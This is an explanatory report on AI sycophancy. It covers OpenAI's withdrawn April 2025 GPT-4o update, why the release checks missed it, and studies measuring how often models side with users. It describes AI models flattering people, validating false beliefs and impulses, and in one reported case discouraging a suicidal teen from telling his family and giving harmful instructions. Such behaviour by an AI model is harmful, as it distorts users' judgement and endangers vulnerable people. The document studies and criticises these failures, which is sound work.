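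This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because real people took part and the researchers knew whether each purchase was right. It was also an easy case, because each customer had one clear requirement, the truth came out immediately, and nobody spent their own money. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop in several stages.

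The travel team could ask for a rating after the flight instead of after the booking. Bookings with wrong dates would then count as failures, but the team would have to wait weeks for the answers, and some travellers would blame the assistant for a delayed plane. To get results sooner, the team could simulate the journey from the booking record.

Collecting ratings later helps only if people have found out by then what went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who had come to believe something false tended to press thumbs-up. No scheduled event exposes that kind of mistake, so a person who enjoyed a flattering falsehood may rate it just as highly a year later.

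## When users rewarded flattery: ChatGPT from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had done well in most tests before release, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained the failure in unusual detail, and reporters and outside researchers have since added evidence that OpenAI did not publish.

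### Four days in April

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The entry for that Friday in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations.

Users complained at once. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe one who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also did worse than praise silly ideas. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

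OpenAI watched the reactions for two days, then late on Sunday night changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, the quickest remedy it had. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could respond faster than Anthropic, which needed weeks to find the causes of its coding assistant's decline, because flattery is easier to recognise than an intermittent error and OpenAI could restore the previous version without knowing the cause.

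### Three small changes and one large one

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

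Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It describes this as an early assessment and has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 2 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows that lead by 0.8 points:

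- after one change, the honest reply leads by 1.2
- after two, it leads by 0.4
- after all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.4

The third change therefore reverses the direction of training, even though it is no bigger than the others. A team that tests the changes one at a time won't see this. If the team tests the combined version, it will see the reversal only if one of the tests measures flattery.

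Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. In the simulated experiments described earlier, models that could tell which users wanted validation learned to give it to those users in particular.

### What each check found

OpenAI's account makes it possible to compare the checks before the release:

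| Check | What it found | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results | Had no specific test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to stop the release | Looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small share of users | People seemed to like the new version | Didn't measure flattery in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly "off" | Didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |

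Researchers at OpenAI were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to choose between favourable test results and a few people's unease. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the model, and they did. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same result. Only the expert testers' unease pointed to the fault, though it was harder to quantify.

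OpenAI promised several reforms:

- Concerns about a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a release even when A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process, and hands-on testing carries more weight.
- Some users can volunteer to try new versions early.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

It also said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let people choose among several personalities.

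Outsiders can check only some of these promises. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in replies containing flagged content. The promise about limitations is easier to check. OpenAI listed known limitations for a voice update that June, but its short entries on changes to ChatGPT's tone in early 2026 describe only improvements.

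### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously. Their article places the decision in a more commercial context than OpenAI's account does. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

According to the article, engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" among its A/B measures but does not report this result.

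The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but any managers who knew of it had a more specific warning than a vague feeling.

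Their descriptions of the replacement differ too. OpenAI says it restored a version with more balanced responses. The newspaper identifies this version as GG, released in late March, and points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. A rollback also restores the earlier version's faults, including any that seemed tolerable until a worse version drew attention to them, but going back further would have removed GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

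If the employees are right about daily return, one of OpenAI's reforms has a weakness. The company blamed short-term feedback and promised to consider the longer term, but HH did better on return visits as well as on immediate preference, so a team that ignored thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and looked only at whether people came back the next day would have released the same version. Long-term satisfaction is therefore a better goal only if the company can distinguish it from dependence.

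OpenAI had some evidence about that difference. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in autumn 2024 and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may talk to ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that use caused these outcomes. But ChatGPT would appear most successful with these heavy users if success were measured by return visits.

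The risk was already known. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which reward models often scored a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a more accurate one.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The April update showed that users may like a flattering model in a test and then object to it in public. The people who complained could have been an unusual minority, so it matters what most people prefer when they haven't been told that the model flatters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models side with users and how that affects people.

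They first gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. An LLM judge, which the researchers had checked against people, decided whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or wanted to do:

| Prompts | Affirmed by models | Affirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | "48% higher" than by people | 39% |
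| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had blamed | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 47% | no figure given |

One poster had left a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

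The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is easy to misread because it may be in percentage points. For personal advice, a chart labels the gap of 48 as a difference from the human rate of 39%. This suggests that the models' rate was about 87% (48 percentage points higher) rather than 58% (48% higher in relative terms).

The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the harmful statements, the typical model gave an explicit verdict in 1,432 of 6,560 cases, so its 47% approval rate amounts to about 10% of all cases. That is still high for prompts that include faking a former supervisor's signature. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts where the community had found the poster at fault. Individual commenters sometimes disagree with that verdict, so a single human adviser would probably have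 sided with some of the posters too.

### An apology that doesn't come

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict based on a Reddit post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, from warm to machine-like, and the second varied whether participants were told the reply came from a human or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

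The table shows how much more, or less, people agreed on a seven-point scale after an approving reply than after a disapproving one:

| | Imagined, tone varied | Imagined, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would ask this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

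When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

People trusted a reply more when they were told a human wrote it, but it swayed their judgement just as much when they were told an AI wrote it. A machine-like tone did not reduce the effect either. Many described the approving models as "objective" or "fair", and users can't give a thumbs-down to flattery they don't notice.

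### How far the experiments go

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that the two kinds of advice lead people in different directions, but not how far approval moved anyone from the view they would have held without advice. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right, and becoming more certain of that would not have been a mistake.

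Effects were also smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. Saying after one conversation that you would use an adviser again is weaker evidence than doing so. The employees' report that users returned more often with HH is evidence from real behaviour for the same conclusion, but OpenAI has not published the numbers.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not represent ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make an assistant seem less empathetic and useful.

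In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single comparison is ideal, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict, and crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results. A close friend might be kinder or blunter than a stranger on Reddit. Measurement can't settle which of them an assistant should resemble, because that is a choice about the assistant's purpose.

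The first experiment partly answers the objection about empathy, because a warm reply in it could express disapproval and a cold one could express approval. Separating warmth from approval may be harder in training than in a written experiment. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues reporting that training a model for warmth can reduce its accuracy and increase sycophancy.

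### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced this difficulty when it replaced GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 became the default for everyone with an account. It was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Five days later, paying users could use GPT-4o again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question". It reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over the first version. That result depends on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". The definition Cheng and colleagues used would count calmly taking the user's side in a quarrel as sycophancy, but OpenAI's would not.

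The promised choice of personalities arrived with GPT-5. Users could pick the sarcastic Cynic, the terse Robot, the relaxed Listener or the playful Nerd, whose training later led ChatGPT to mention goblins often. In November OpenAI added presets such as Friendly, Professional and Candid, and in December it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people who want a brisk assistant and people who want a friendly one use the same model. They don't necessarily change how often the model agrees with the user, and the experiment with tone suggests that undeserved approval would be as persuasive from Robot as from Listener.

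OpenAI was still under pressure to please users. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. In its August statement of what it optimises for, OpenAI had played down time spent but counted return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

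OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone in 2026. It made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January and its replies more measured in February. In March it reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3. These phrases invite another message, so a company that maximised only conversation length would have had a reason to keep them.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

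On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. That share understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only paying users had been able to select it since August.

GPT-4o's defenders said that GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength. It would be unfair to treat their preference as just an effect of flattery. Someone who used GPT-4o for a year to draft letters, think through a divorce or get through lonely evenings may know more about whether it helped than any benchmark can show. These users had built habits around a product that OpenAI then changed, first without letting them keep the old version and later with two weeks' notice. The evidence that flattery distorts judgement is based on averages across thousands of people, so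 it doesn't show that a particular user was worse off.

However, people in the experiments who received flattering replies rated them highly and thought them fair, so satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant's advice is good. Keeping GPT-4o available only to people who asked for it would also have concentrated its use among those most attached to it. OpenAI could have learned more by asking these users what they would miss. If they named warmth, humour or a good memory for their lives, a new model might offer these without agreeing too much.

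### Users in distress

The dispute over GPT-4o was also about users' mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users had come to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that they could talk to spirits or had made a mathematical discovery that threatened the internet.

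In March 2025, before OpenAI released HH, a Californian teenager named Adam Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT. He died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him harmful instructions. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to PolitiFact, seven other parties filed lawsuits in November, with claims including wrongful death and negligence. The cases were still pending in December. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

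OpenAI had been searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5's release it analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Problems this rare are very hard to detect in an A/B test. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 20% rise from 0.07% takes about 570,000 users per version. A small test in April 2025 would have missed an increase like this even if OpenAI had been measuring it.

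OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. In October it updated GPT-5, with advice from mental health experts, to recognise distress better and direct people to help. It also changed its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to cover delusions and mania and to discourage replies that could isolate people from friends and family. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18 so that it could give them extra protections.

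Outside experts found some of this effective. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since improved its safeguards for long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had studied ChatGPT's users also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

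### Did later models flatter less?

Whether a model has become less flattering depends on what counts as flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy arises during training, uses three tests. They measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares the user's opinion on a subjective matter, and how far it protects the user's self-image. A model could improve on the first test and get worse on the third.

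OpenAI's own figures show a large drop in sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that in OpenAI's targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% of GPT-5's. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The real-use figures are more informative about everyday conversations, but OpenAI chose the definition, ran the measurement and had an interest in the outcome.

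One independent test is consistent with this. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play users in 14 risky or exploratory scenarios and rated overt praise and sycophancy in each reply. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) summarises their results, with an average intensity of 1.66 for GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 0.78 for GPT-5. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API, the interface for software developers. Kirgis and colleagues did not report whether the difference between ChatGPT and the API was statistically significant. If it is real, ChatGPT's system prompt may have reduced the flattery, and tests that use only the API may misjudge what ordinary users see.

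Broader tests are less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 102 models from 17 companies, including the main chat models of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's view than against it, and sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024 (a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77). About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The average doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4o, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI had moved ahead of its competitors.

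Researchers at Stanford got a worse result when they repeated old experiments. They gave 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, the original prompts from studies of 50 known habits and weaknesses. Almost half of the 50, including miscounting the letters in "strawberry", had practically disappeared. Sycophancy was one of three that had become stronger, according to Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

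These findings can all be correct. Developers have most reason to remove overt praise, because it embarrassed OpenAI in 2025, users can recognise it, and an LLM judge can count it. Selecting arguments that favour the user is less conspicuous. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes ChatGPT's users as similarly divided in September 2026. Many felt that it had become less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, and the reporter wondered whether the flattery had only become harder to spot. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, criticises the research for not asking people whether they perceive the replies as sycophantic. Such surveys would help identify obvious praise, but they would miss approval that people mistake for objectivity.

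Judging a model by single replies can also make it look better than it is. Researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that models that first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, could give in after several rounds of pressure. According to the university, as reported in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

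OpenAI has continued to revise its Model Spec, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes that November in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He thought the document solid but complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and gave no guidance for difficult cases. One such case is when a user describes only their own side of a quarrel, because the assistant has to disagree without knowing what the other person would say.

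Users' conversations with ChatGPT contain the evidence that would settle how much it has improved. OpenAI could let independent researchers apply one fixed definition of sycophancy to random samples from each release, with privacy protections like those Anthropic used when it opened its conversation data to outsiders in 2026. OpenAI's release notes up to the autumn of 2026 describe many changes of tone but give no sycophancy score for any of them.
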